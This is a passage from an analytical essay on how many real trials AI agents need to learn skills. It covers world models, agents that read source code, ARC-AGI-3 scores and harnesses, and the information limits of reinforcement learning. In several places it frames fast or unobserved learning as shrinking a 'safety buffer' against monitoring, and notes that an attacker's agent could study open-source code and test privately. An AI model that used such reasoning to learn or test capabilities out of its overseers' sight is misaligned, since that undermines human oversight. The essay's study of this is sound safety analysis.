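In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a randomly generated world, an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. The player must first obtain a series of items in order, from logs to an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch by playing for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second. Every trained copy found at least one diamond during training, but by the end the program found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

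Dreamer 4 learned without playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. A world model with 1.6 billion parameters learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which the researchers had derived from events in the recordings. Finally, it improved on this imitation through reinforcement learning inside the world model.

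The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour Minecraft episodes, prompting it with a series of intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that understands images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got past making sticks. Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT with about a hundredth of the data, but was still far worse than an experienced person.

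Dreamer 4 avoided real trials during training by learning from recordings of other people's play, not by needing less experience than DreamerV3. The recordings contain nearly twice as many hours of play as DreamerV3 used, although Dreamer 4 also faced a harder version of the game, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Because it didn't practice in the game itself, someone monitoring the game for an agent playing badly as it learned would have seen nothing until Dreamer 4 was already trained.

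Most recordings on the web don't include the player's keystrokes, so Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the actions for only some of it. They measured how closely the predicted video matched the real one, on a scale from 0% for a model that saw no actions to 100% for one that saw them all. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With only 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%. The model also learned to predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game for which it had seen only unlabelled video, scoring 76% and 80%. These tests covered only the world model. The agent that found diamonds had all the action labels, so nobody has yet shown that 100 hours of them are enough to train such an agent.

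A world model of a narrower setting needs even fewer recordings. Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models*, trained one on 28 hours of Bleeding Edge, a multiplayer fighting game, instead of about a year of play. Over long stretches, its predictions were more stable than those of the model trained on the full year. But it covered one character instead of 13, and the researchers picked its 28 hours from the full year to cover the whole map, which they couldn't have done without the year of recordings. They also didn't train an agent inside the model, which would have been a harder test of its accuracy.

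### Small errors grow, and agents seek them out

World models would remove the need for real trials altogether if they were perfect. In practice, each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, including its errors. Suppose a model predicts the position of a robot's hand. Every step adds an error of 1 millimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%, because a hand in slightly the wrong place also moves slightly wrongly. After n steps the error in millimetres is:

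**eₙ = (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1**

The error grows to 6 millimetres after five steps, 32 after 15, and more than a metre after 50. A model that adds only a tenth as much error at each step reaches 32 millimetres after about 37 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate therefore makes its useful predictions only about two and a half times as long. This is why DreamerV3 predicts only 15 steps ahead and uses its critic to estimate the rewards after that. Wang and colleagues think that even 15 steps may be too many.

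Errors do more damage when an agent is choosing between plans. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best will typically seem to be worth about 75 points but still earn only 50. The agent picks it because the model overrates it. If the agent trains further inside the model, it repeats whatever the model overrates and may move into situations that the real data never covered, where the model's errors are largest. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, call the result "wormholes", which are shortcuts the planner finds that exist only in the model.

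Real trials correct errors in the world model. When DreamerV3 tries a shortcut that works only in the model, it fails in the real game, and the failure becomes training data for the model. An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct its model this way. Dreamer 4 therefore starts its imagined runs from recorded situations, and its training penalizes it for straying too far from what human players would do. This makes it more reliable but limits how far it can go beyond the people it learned from.

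Zhou and colleagues try to prevent wormholes by splitting the planning between two models. One generates states that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps, and the other finds the actions that lead there. A penalty makes the planner less likely to choose very unusual states, which are the most likely to be impossible. In simulated mazes and a block-pushing task, this method performed 135% better than planning with a single model. Errors still accumulate, but over a few long jumps instead of hundreds of small steps.

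### Using the model only to choose better trials

*Q-Learning with World Models*, by Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), describes a more cautious approach. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Before each real action, the policy in their program, QWM, proposes several options, and a world model predicts the next few steps for each. QWM scores each option by combining its Q-learning estimate with the value of the predicted states, then takes the best one. It trains only on the real outcome, so a bad prediction may waste a trial but can't directly teach the program something false.

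Dong and colleagues tested QWM on simulated robot arms that had to lift a block, move a can, fit a nut onto a peg, and assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. QWM learned with fewer real steps than seven methods that don't use a world model, and adding its search to two existing algorithms improved both. The gains were particularly clear on the harder tasks. Prediction errors grew with depth, so looking further ahead didn't always help. The best results came from giving later predictions little weight.

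QWM also beat EfficientZero V2, which succeeded only at the lifting task within the training budget. This comparison is less fair because QWM made 20 training updates per real step, while EfficientZero V2 made 0.4, the rate its designers recommend. QWM also learned from human demonstrations, and Dong and colleagues state that the demonstrations were identical only for QWM and the methods without world models.

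This approach reduces N by making each real trial more informative, but it can't reduce N to zero because agents still learn only from the real environment. Some of the safety buffer will remain if agents have to work this way in the physical world, but much less will remain if they can rely on imagined experience.

### How good can an imagined game be?

Kim tested how much of a skill an agent can learn inside a world model when the real data is fixed. For each of the 26 Atari games, Kim collected 100,000 steps of play from an expert program that sometimes acted at random. The share of random actions started at 100% and fell to 20% over the first tenth of the data, so that the data would include mistakes as well as good play. Kim then trained world models of different sizes on this data, and trained new agents entirely inside the best ones.

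On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the median agent scored 0.77 in the real game. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest, the new agents did better than the expert. The results suggest that two hours of well-chosen play can contain most of what an agent needs to learn an Atari game. The play was well chosen only because the expert had already practised for hundreds of millions of steps in the real game. If those steps are counted, the method saved no real practice for the first agent, but it would save a great deal for each later one because the expert's records can be copied. The need for practice therefore protects an activity only until one agent has mastered it and somebody has shared the records.

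Kim also found that making a world model bigger doesn't always help when data is scarce. When Kim trained a separate model for each of 26 games, larger models predicted better in 12 games, no better or worse in six, and worse in another six. In the other two, performance fell and then recovered as the models grew. When Kim trained one model on all the games, larger versions never did worse once they were big enough to fit the training data. This shared model was less accurate on each game than a separate model of the same size. But a developer with a lot of computing power and varied data can keep enlarging a shared model without finding the right size for each new task.

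### Reading the rules instead of learning them

The source code of a software environment is a perfect world model of it. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), gave this code to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The agent read how the environment worked and wrote an ordinary program to control the player. It could then test the program, look at what went wrong and revise it. In the final evaluation, the program received only the observations that the reinforcement learning programs received, and it ran without further help from the language model.

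The researchers set a target score for each of 16 tasks and counted the real steps needed to reach it.

| Task | Coding agent | Best conventional result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door and reach a goal | 1,789 | 400,000 (DreamerV3) |
| Find a goal in four connected rooms | 3,651 | 3,100,000 (DreamerV3) |
| Win a StarCraft II skirmish, three units against five | 19,409 | 1,617,569 (QMIX) |
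| Land a spacecraft without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 (DreamerV3) |
| Walk on two legs over gentle ground | 529,773 | 633,333 (PPO) |

Even these numbers probably overstate how much the coding agent had to learn by trial. The count stops at the first 100-game check that met the target. If it includes that check, as seems likely, the key-and-door task averaged no more than 18 steps a game, and almost all of the 1,789 steps were used to confirm that a finished program worked. In another set of tasks, where a player follows written instructions in a small grid world, the coding agent wrote programs that succeeded every time without any demonstrations or practice.

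The advantage was much smaller for walking, and it disappeared on the hardest control problems. When Zhang and colleagues also had the agent learn from fixed recordings, it scored 59.9 on average on simulated running and hopping, compared with 80.6 for the best conventional method. On tasks with a simulated robotic hand, it scored 17.4, compared with 34.8 for plain imitation. A programmer who knows the equations of motion still doesn't know exactly how hard to push with each joint, and short written rules capture that kind of skill badly.

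The coding agent also had a great deal of prior knowledge from its training, so the step counts don't isolate the value of the source code. Factories, markets and human bodies also have no source code to download. An attacker targeting open-source software, however, can read the code and run a private copy of it. Needing many trials adds very little safety in that case, because the agent can work out much of the answer by reading and test the rest unobserved.

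## What do pretraining and in-context learning change?

The coding agent that Zhang and colleagues tested could read the rules of its environment. An agent in an unfamiliar system usually can't, and has to infer the rules from the results of its actions. How many trials this takes depends heavily on what the agent expects before it starts.

### A prior measured in bits

Suppose a machine follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and a learner has to find out which. Each trial answers a yes-or-no question, and a well-chosen trial rules out half of the remaining rules. One trial leaves 512, two leave 256, and ten leave only the true one. An answer that halves the possibilities carries one bit of information, so the learner needs ten bits.

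Now suppose the learner has met many similar machines and gives the true rule a one-in-four chance from the start. It can choose a first trial that splits the total probability in half, and a second that splits what is left. After those two trials only the true rule remains. In general, if a learner gives the true rule a prior probability of p, it needs about this many trials:

**trials = log₂(1/p)**

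A prior can also mislead. A learner that gives the true rule a one-in-a-million chance will need about 20 trials, twice as many as one that starts with every rule equally likely, and a learner that gives it no chance will never find it. People have the same problem. In Dubey's platform game, misleading objects slowed players more than plain blocks did.

The formula assumes that the learner chooses its trials well and draws every available conclusion from them. A learner that tests one rule at a time would need about 512 trials on average to find the true rule among 1,024. Learning quickly therefore requires both a good prior and good reasoning about what to try next.

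### Learning without changing the weights

Pretraining supplies such priors on a very large scale, because the model's weights roughly reflect which rules are common in game manuals, physics textbooks and program code. In-context learning then works like fast inference, in which the model compares the rules it has learned with the evidence in its context and acts on those that fit. The analogy is loose because a language model, unlike EMPA, keeps no explicit list of candidate rules.

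OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting widely known in 2020. Researchers put a few solved examples into the model's input and let it continue the pattern. GPT-3 got three-digit additions right 34% of the time without examples and 80% with them. A handful of sums can't teach addition, so the examples must mostly have helped the model identify which of its existing abilities the task called for.

Those examples came from people. An agent that learns by trial has to produce its own evidence. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when the agent improves from that evidence without a weight update. In 2022, DeepMind researchers introduced Algorithm Distillation, one way to train such an agent. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning program on many small tasks and saved its whole learning history, from early mistakes to skilled play. They then trained a transformer, the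 type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, it had to imitate the improvement as well as the final skill. On a new task from the same family, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights fixed, and it needed less experience than the program it had imitated.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent extended this to a simulated 3D world in 2023. After reinforcement learning on a huge variety of generated tasks, it adapted to unfamiliar ones within minutes, about as fast as people did. Both systems learned new tasks quickly only because they had already practised many related ones.

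A model can sometimes learn a useful prior from much less data than a large part of the web. The ARC-AGI tests began with grid puzzles, where the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer that trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half and solved 44% of the test puzzles. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. The same method reached only 7% on the harder second version. The best pretrained models now score 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

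### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player has to find the kind of evidence that those puzzles supply. The test has 135 small games. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules, the objects or the goal, and the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The player can expect little more than that objects persist, that things may fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals.

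The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To prevent lucky wins, the designers ran a program that acted at random for a million steps and required it to fail every level after the first. Observation is much more useful than luck, because each new picture can carry far more than one bit. A picture of 4,096 squares in 16 colours can in principle carry 16,384 bits, although most of it is usually predictable.

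The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The foundation therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person can't necessarily solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. People finished the whole game in 145 of these attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user compares the foundation's headline contrast between people and machines to p-hacking, or searching data until the desired result appears.

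The score measures action efficiency, the number of actions an agent needs compared with people. Reasoning and other internal steps don't count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then:

**level score = (h / a)²**

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. But the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so an agent that could finish every level with six times the baseline would score zero. We therefore can't infer from a very low score how many actions the agent would have needed.

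The baseline was originally the second-best tester's performance on each level. ARC Prize found that this gave too much weight to luck, because on at least one level an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route. It changed the baseline to the median performance of the people who completed the level and raised an agent's maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. These changes together added about half a percentage point to both human and machine scores, far too little to explain the scores that followed.

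### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores depend on both the model and its harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and actions. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every model and keeps only limited notes between turns. A provider adapter instead uses the memory features that the developer built for its model.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
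|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports the June record, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the Opus 5 score. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results of 4 December, gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models. ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so three companies had models close to the maximum by mid-November.

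The number of actions matters more for the safety buffer than the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so Astra's lead would probably be larger if all testers were included.

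ARC Prize now says that the strongest models either fail to understand a game or, once they work out its mechanics, generally play about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the organisers had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration. ARC Prize says this is still true of brute-force methods.

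The result also counts against an argument in the foundation's paper. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April that reasoning models can automate only fields where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The games were meant to make background knowledge nearly useless, and within a level the only feedback on progress is what the player can see. Astra still finished nearly all of them five months later.

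Learning from few actions was expensive. The 99.9% run on the 55 games used to test commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Like the world-model programs, Astra replaced trials with computation, but it had never practised these games and did the computation while playing.

The September figures have held up so far. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised five of its published GPT-6 metrics after the launch. But ARC Prize ran the two Astra tests itself, and its page still lists 62.7% and 99.9%.

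### How the models worked out the rules

Earlier models often saw what an action did without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. It lists this problem as one of three common failures, under the name "True Local Effect, False World Model". Some attempts also went wrong because the model dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. In terms of the bits example, these models got the evidence but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

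Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. They recorded where objects were, which squares controlled them and what Astra planned to do next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a moving part. The notes work as a small world model. Opus 5 had also turned games into algebra, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

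Astra wrote its world models as programs when the foundation gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one that modelled the moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. The human testers had no such tools, so this version of the test isn't a fair comparison with people. The result does show that a model can write down an environment's rules from observation and then plan with them, much as Zhang's agent planned after reading the source code.

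Zeng, Wang and colleagues had already built a harness called Schema around this idea, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026).

1. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects and what it needs to track about them.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far.
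4. It plans inside the program and acts.
5. When a prediction fails, it corrects the program and plans again.

With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them. Even so, Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard harness, so the change in software raised its score about sevenfold with the same weights.

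A simpler change also helped Sol a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises older material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

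In-context learning can use only what is in the working input. If the harness deletes the conclusions from the first 20 trials, the model has to reach them again, and some of the evidence for them may be gone. Part of what looked like slow learning in July was therefore poor memory within a single game. After the game ends, keeping what the model learned is a separate problem.

### Did the model or the harness do the learning?

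People disagreed about which of the two Astra scores counts. Constantin points out that the most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model. Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with reasoning turned off, but only 62.7% in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

That criticism of the comparison is fair, but the model still matters a great deal, since Astra learned much faster than Sol in both setups. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With the developer's memory features, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on harder, hidden ones.

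In the run with reasoning off, most of the adapter's gain probably came from a better record of the game, since there should have been little private reasoning to keep. Astra's scores in the standard harness are consistent with this explanation: 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% with reasoning set to low. With reasoning off, Astra may have done more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness carries over to the next turn.

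The foundation at first kept special harnesses out of its official results because it wanted to measure the model rather than human ingenuity. It had good evidence for caution, since a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. momom2 thought the ban was unreasonable and guessed that ARC-AGI-3 would become easy once developers trained models to build their own harness as a first step. Astra's notes and programs are close to a harness of this kind.

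In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the foundation reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

The standard harness is useful for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to how much practice an agent needs, because anyone who deploys an agent, including an attacker, will choose the software that works best. Harnesses also make the safety buffer harder to measure. In July, an official score of 7.8% suggested that Sol was very poor at learning unfamiliar games, but the same model scored 95% on the public set with Schema. A test in a basic harness can therefore greatly overstate how many trials an existing model needs, and better software can remove the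 difference without new training.

### Had the models seen similar games?

Pretraining might have included puzzles much like the test, as seems to have happened with the earlier versions. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

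The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent a repeat. They kept 110 of the 135 games hidden and deliberately made them different from the public ones. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. But the foundation has to send 55 of the hidden games through the developers' own systems to test their models, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Outsiders also can't rule out that developers generated thousands of similar games for training.

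The foundation's annual competition avoids the leak because entries run offline on the other 55 hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's competition with a score of 72.56%. But Tufa Labs built its entry specifically for this test, so the result doesn't show how well the entry would learn anything else.

Training on similar games would weaken the claim that Astra can learn anything new from a few trials, but it would do less to restore the safety buffer. In the bits example, the one-in-four prior helps the learner equally whether it came from general reading or from a thousand imitation machines. An attacker who can generate realistic practice versions of a task could give an agent the same kind of head start. The buffer would then remain only for tasks that resemble neither the general pretraining data nor the generated practice.

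Smaller models don't yet have this ability. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89% on the original puzzles but 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% and 5.8%. A model can be good at puzzles that supply all the evidence and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently.

### Small worlds and messy ones

The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide very favourable conditions for learning. Nothing changes while the agent thinks, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a solution. Most people who finish a game do so within minutes. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't call Astra artificial general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, doubts that such abilities will be robust in open-ended tasks.

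An unfamiliar program running on a private computer usually gives the same output for the same input, responds in milliseconds and can be restarted after a mistake. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that the strongest models can learn systems like this in about as few trials as a person, or fewer. Someone trying to detect an agent by its early mistakes would have less to observe than with a human beginner.

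The results are much weaker evidence about people, markets and living cells, which may respond differently each time the same action is taken. In the bits example, suppose each yes-or-no answer is right only 60% of the time. Each trial then carries about 0.03 bits instead of one, so a learner facing 1,024 equally likely rules needs roughly 340 trials instead of ten. The prior that cut ten trials to two would cut 340 to about 70. If each trial were a week-long laboratory experiment that couldn't start until the previous one had finished, those 70 would still take more than a year.

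## How many trials does lasting learning take?

An agent that works out an unfamiliar system in a few dozen trials may have to start again in the next session, because it loses what it learned in context when the session ends. Suppose it learns by trial and error that a company's accounts software rejects dates written month first. If it writes "day first" in a memory file, and its harness loads that file in the next session, it keeps the lesson without any change to its weights. A weight update would make the model write dates day first without a reminder, but it might then also do so for American customers.

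A memory file and a weight update both count as lasting learning here. An agent can reuse a dangerous skill stored in either, though it has to read the memory file before acting. The two can take vastly different numbers of trials to produce.

### One bit per attempt

Developers usually write the results of practice into a language model's weights through reinforcement learning. If the reward for each attempt is only a pass or a fail, the most information one attempt can carry, in bits, is:

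**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

When the model's success rate p is 50%, the result of each attempt provides one bit of information, like a coin toss. At 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits on average. A success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure provides about 0.014 bits because it was nearly certain.

Ordinary text carries much more information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining, so a line of 20 tokens is worth about 60 bits. The table shows how many hour-long tasks one agent would have to run, one after another, day and night, to gain as much.

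| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Attempts to match one line of text | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 60 | 2.5 days |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 128 | 5 days |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 743 | 31 days |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 5,260 | 7 months |

Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining by how much information each provides per unit of computation. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering gets less than one bit of information from the whole attempt. Ord guesses that an attempt uses a million tokens on agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

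Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either source. Partial credit can increase the information in a result. Many of the bits in ordinary text are worthless, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reinforcement learning has worked far better than this arithmetic suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to Ord and to Patel, who had made a similar argument. It points out that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Strong gains often appear within the first ten steps.

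The essay's explanation is that the few bits in a pass or fail result are all about whether the model can do the task, such as fixing a program or solving an equation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, and most of those words have no bearing on that ability. The density of the signal isn't all that matters, because in practice reinforcement learning works better than training the model to imitate its own successful attempts word by word, even though imitation gives it a signal on every token.

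The speed is less impressive when measured in trials. One training step often includes hundreds or thousands of attempts, so ten steps can easily mean 10,000 trials. The essay also acknowledges that reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong. It can make small, precise changes to a model, but it can't teach one a language from scratch. Much of its speed therefore depends on pretraining, which raises the success rate, p. According to the table, a model that starts with a 10% success rate gets about 40 times as much information from each attempt as one that starts at 0.1%.

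It is less clear whether developers can keep making progress by adding more attempts. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

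### One example, nearly two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for mathematics on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36% to 74%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75%.

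Learning from one example still took many trials. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model made 1,024 attempts per step. It reached its best score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. That is feasible in algebra, where a program can check an answer with very little computation. If each attempt took an hour, one agent would need about 217 years to make that many.

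The model could also nearly solve the problem before training, giving the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of samples. The official answer was 12.8, so the training rewarded a small rounding error. The model's test score rose by 27 points even when the researchers removed the reward and only encouraged it to vary its output. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from drawing out abilities the model already had, including presenting its answers in the expected format. Training on a single example added only five points for another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

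*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) went further and designed one problem that combined several sciences. Training on it improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and did better than training on larger datasets. Results like these show that developers may need very few written problems, but they are poor evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar skill from a few attempts.

### Reading why an attempt failed

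A failed program usually produces an error message, and a failed negotiation produces a reply. Pass/fail training discards this information. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses it without changing the model's weights.

1. The system tries its current instructions on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its actions and any feedback.
2. A language model reads the record, works out which instruction caused the trouble and rewrites it.
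3. The system tries the new instructions on the same tasks and keeps them if the score improves.
4. It goes on developing any version that does best on at least one task, so that an early favourite doesn't end the search.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. Both used the open model Qwen3 8B on six tasks, including answering questions from several documents and protecting private information. The model's average score was 45.2 before training. GRPO raised it to 48.9 with 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA raised it to 54.9 with 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per task. GRPO did better on competition mathematics.

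GEPA needed only 243 to 1,179 attempts to match GRPO's best score on the tasks used to compare versions. Most of those attempts tested whether new instructions were better. On one task, GEPA drew its lessons from six attempts. Instructions it wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on a different model, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to change the weights. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes because line 73 divides by zero. The method shows the model its program again with the error message, and records the probability it now assigns to each token. Tokens that led to the crash will tend to become less likely. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so it learns which part of the attempt was wrong.

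On contest programming problems, this method, called SDPO, reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts and eventually scored higher, 48.8% against 41.2%. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Pass/fail training doesn't help on such problems, because it has nothing to reinforce before the first success. But the learner has to be able to understand its own mistakes. SDPO's advantage was small on small models, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

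A stronger model can do the grading instead. In on-policy distillation, this teacher grades every token of a student model's own attempts. In one test in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), reinforcement learning took 70 steps to train a teacher, and a student starting from the same weights caught up in fewer than ten. In another, the student practised on a single mathematics problem and roughly matched its teacher after 5,120 graded attempts.

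Large developers have adopted on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teachers. But someone first has to train a teacher that has the skill, so the method mainly reduces the practice that later learners need.

### Learn in context, then write it down

The largest reduction in trials in the 2026 research comes from Experience Distillation, the method in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* that learns in context first and updates the weights afterwards. An agent attempts a task several times with its earlier attempts in context. The researchers then return to each recorded decision and have the model decide again with the experience still in context. Finally, they train the model to make the new decision without that context, which takes no further trials.

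| What the model had | Success on 749 software tasks | Average score in six text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Its own past attempts in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| The distilled experience, with nothing in context | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Ordinary training on the same records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with many more attempts | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many attempts on the software tasks and 57 times as many in the games. These ratios may be somewhat too high, because the comparison counts every attempt in each program's training run, even if its best score came early. Ordinary training on the records failed almost completely, probably because it taught the model to repeat its old actions, including the bad ones.

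The gains also accumulated. In a separate test, the agent played each text adventure four times, then the researchers distilled the experience and cleared the context. After five of these cycles, or 20 trials per game, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.

However, most of these tests checked whether the model could repeat a task it had already practised. On 494 new software tasks, its success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. A few trials were enough to store solutions in the weights, but they improved the model's general skill at fixing software much less. An agent that repeatedly has to get into the same system might need only the stored solution.

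Spending more computation on the same trials raised the share of the in-context gain that survived on the software tasks from 32% to 65%. The researchers did this by generating 16 sets of revised decisions from each recorded trial instead of one.

### New lessons can damage old ones

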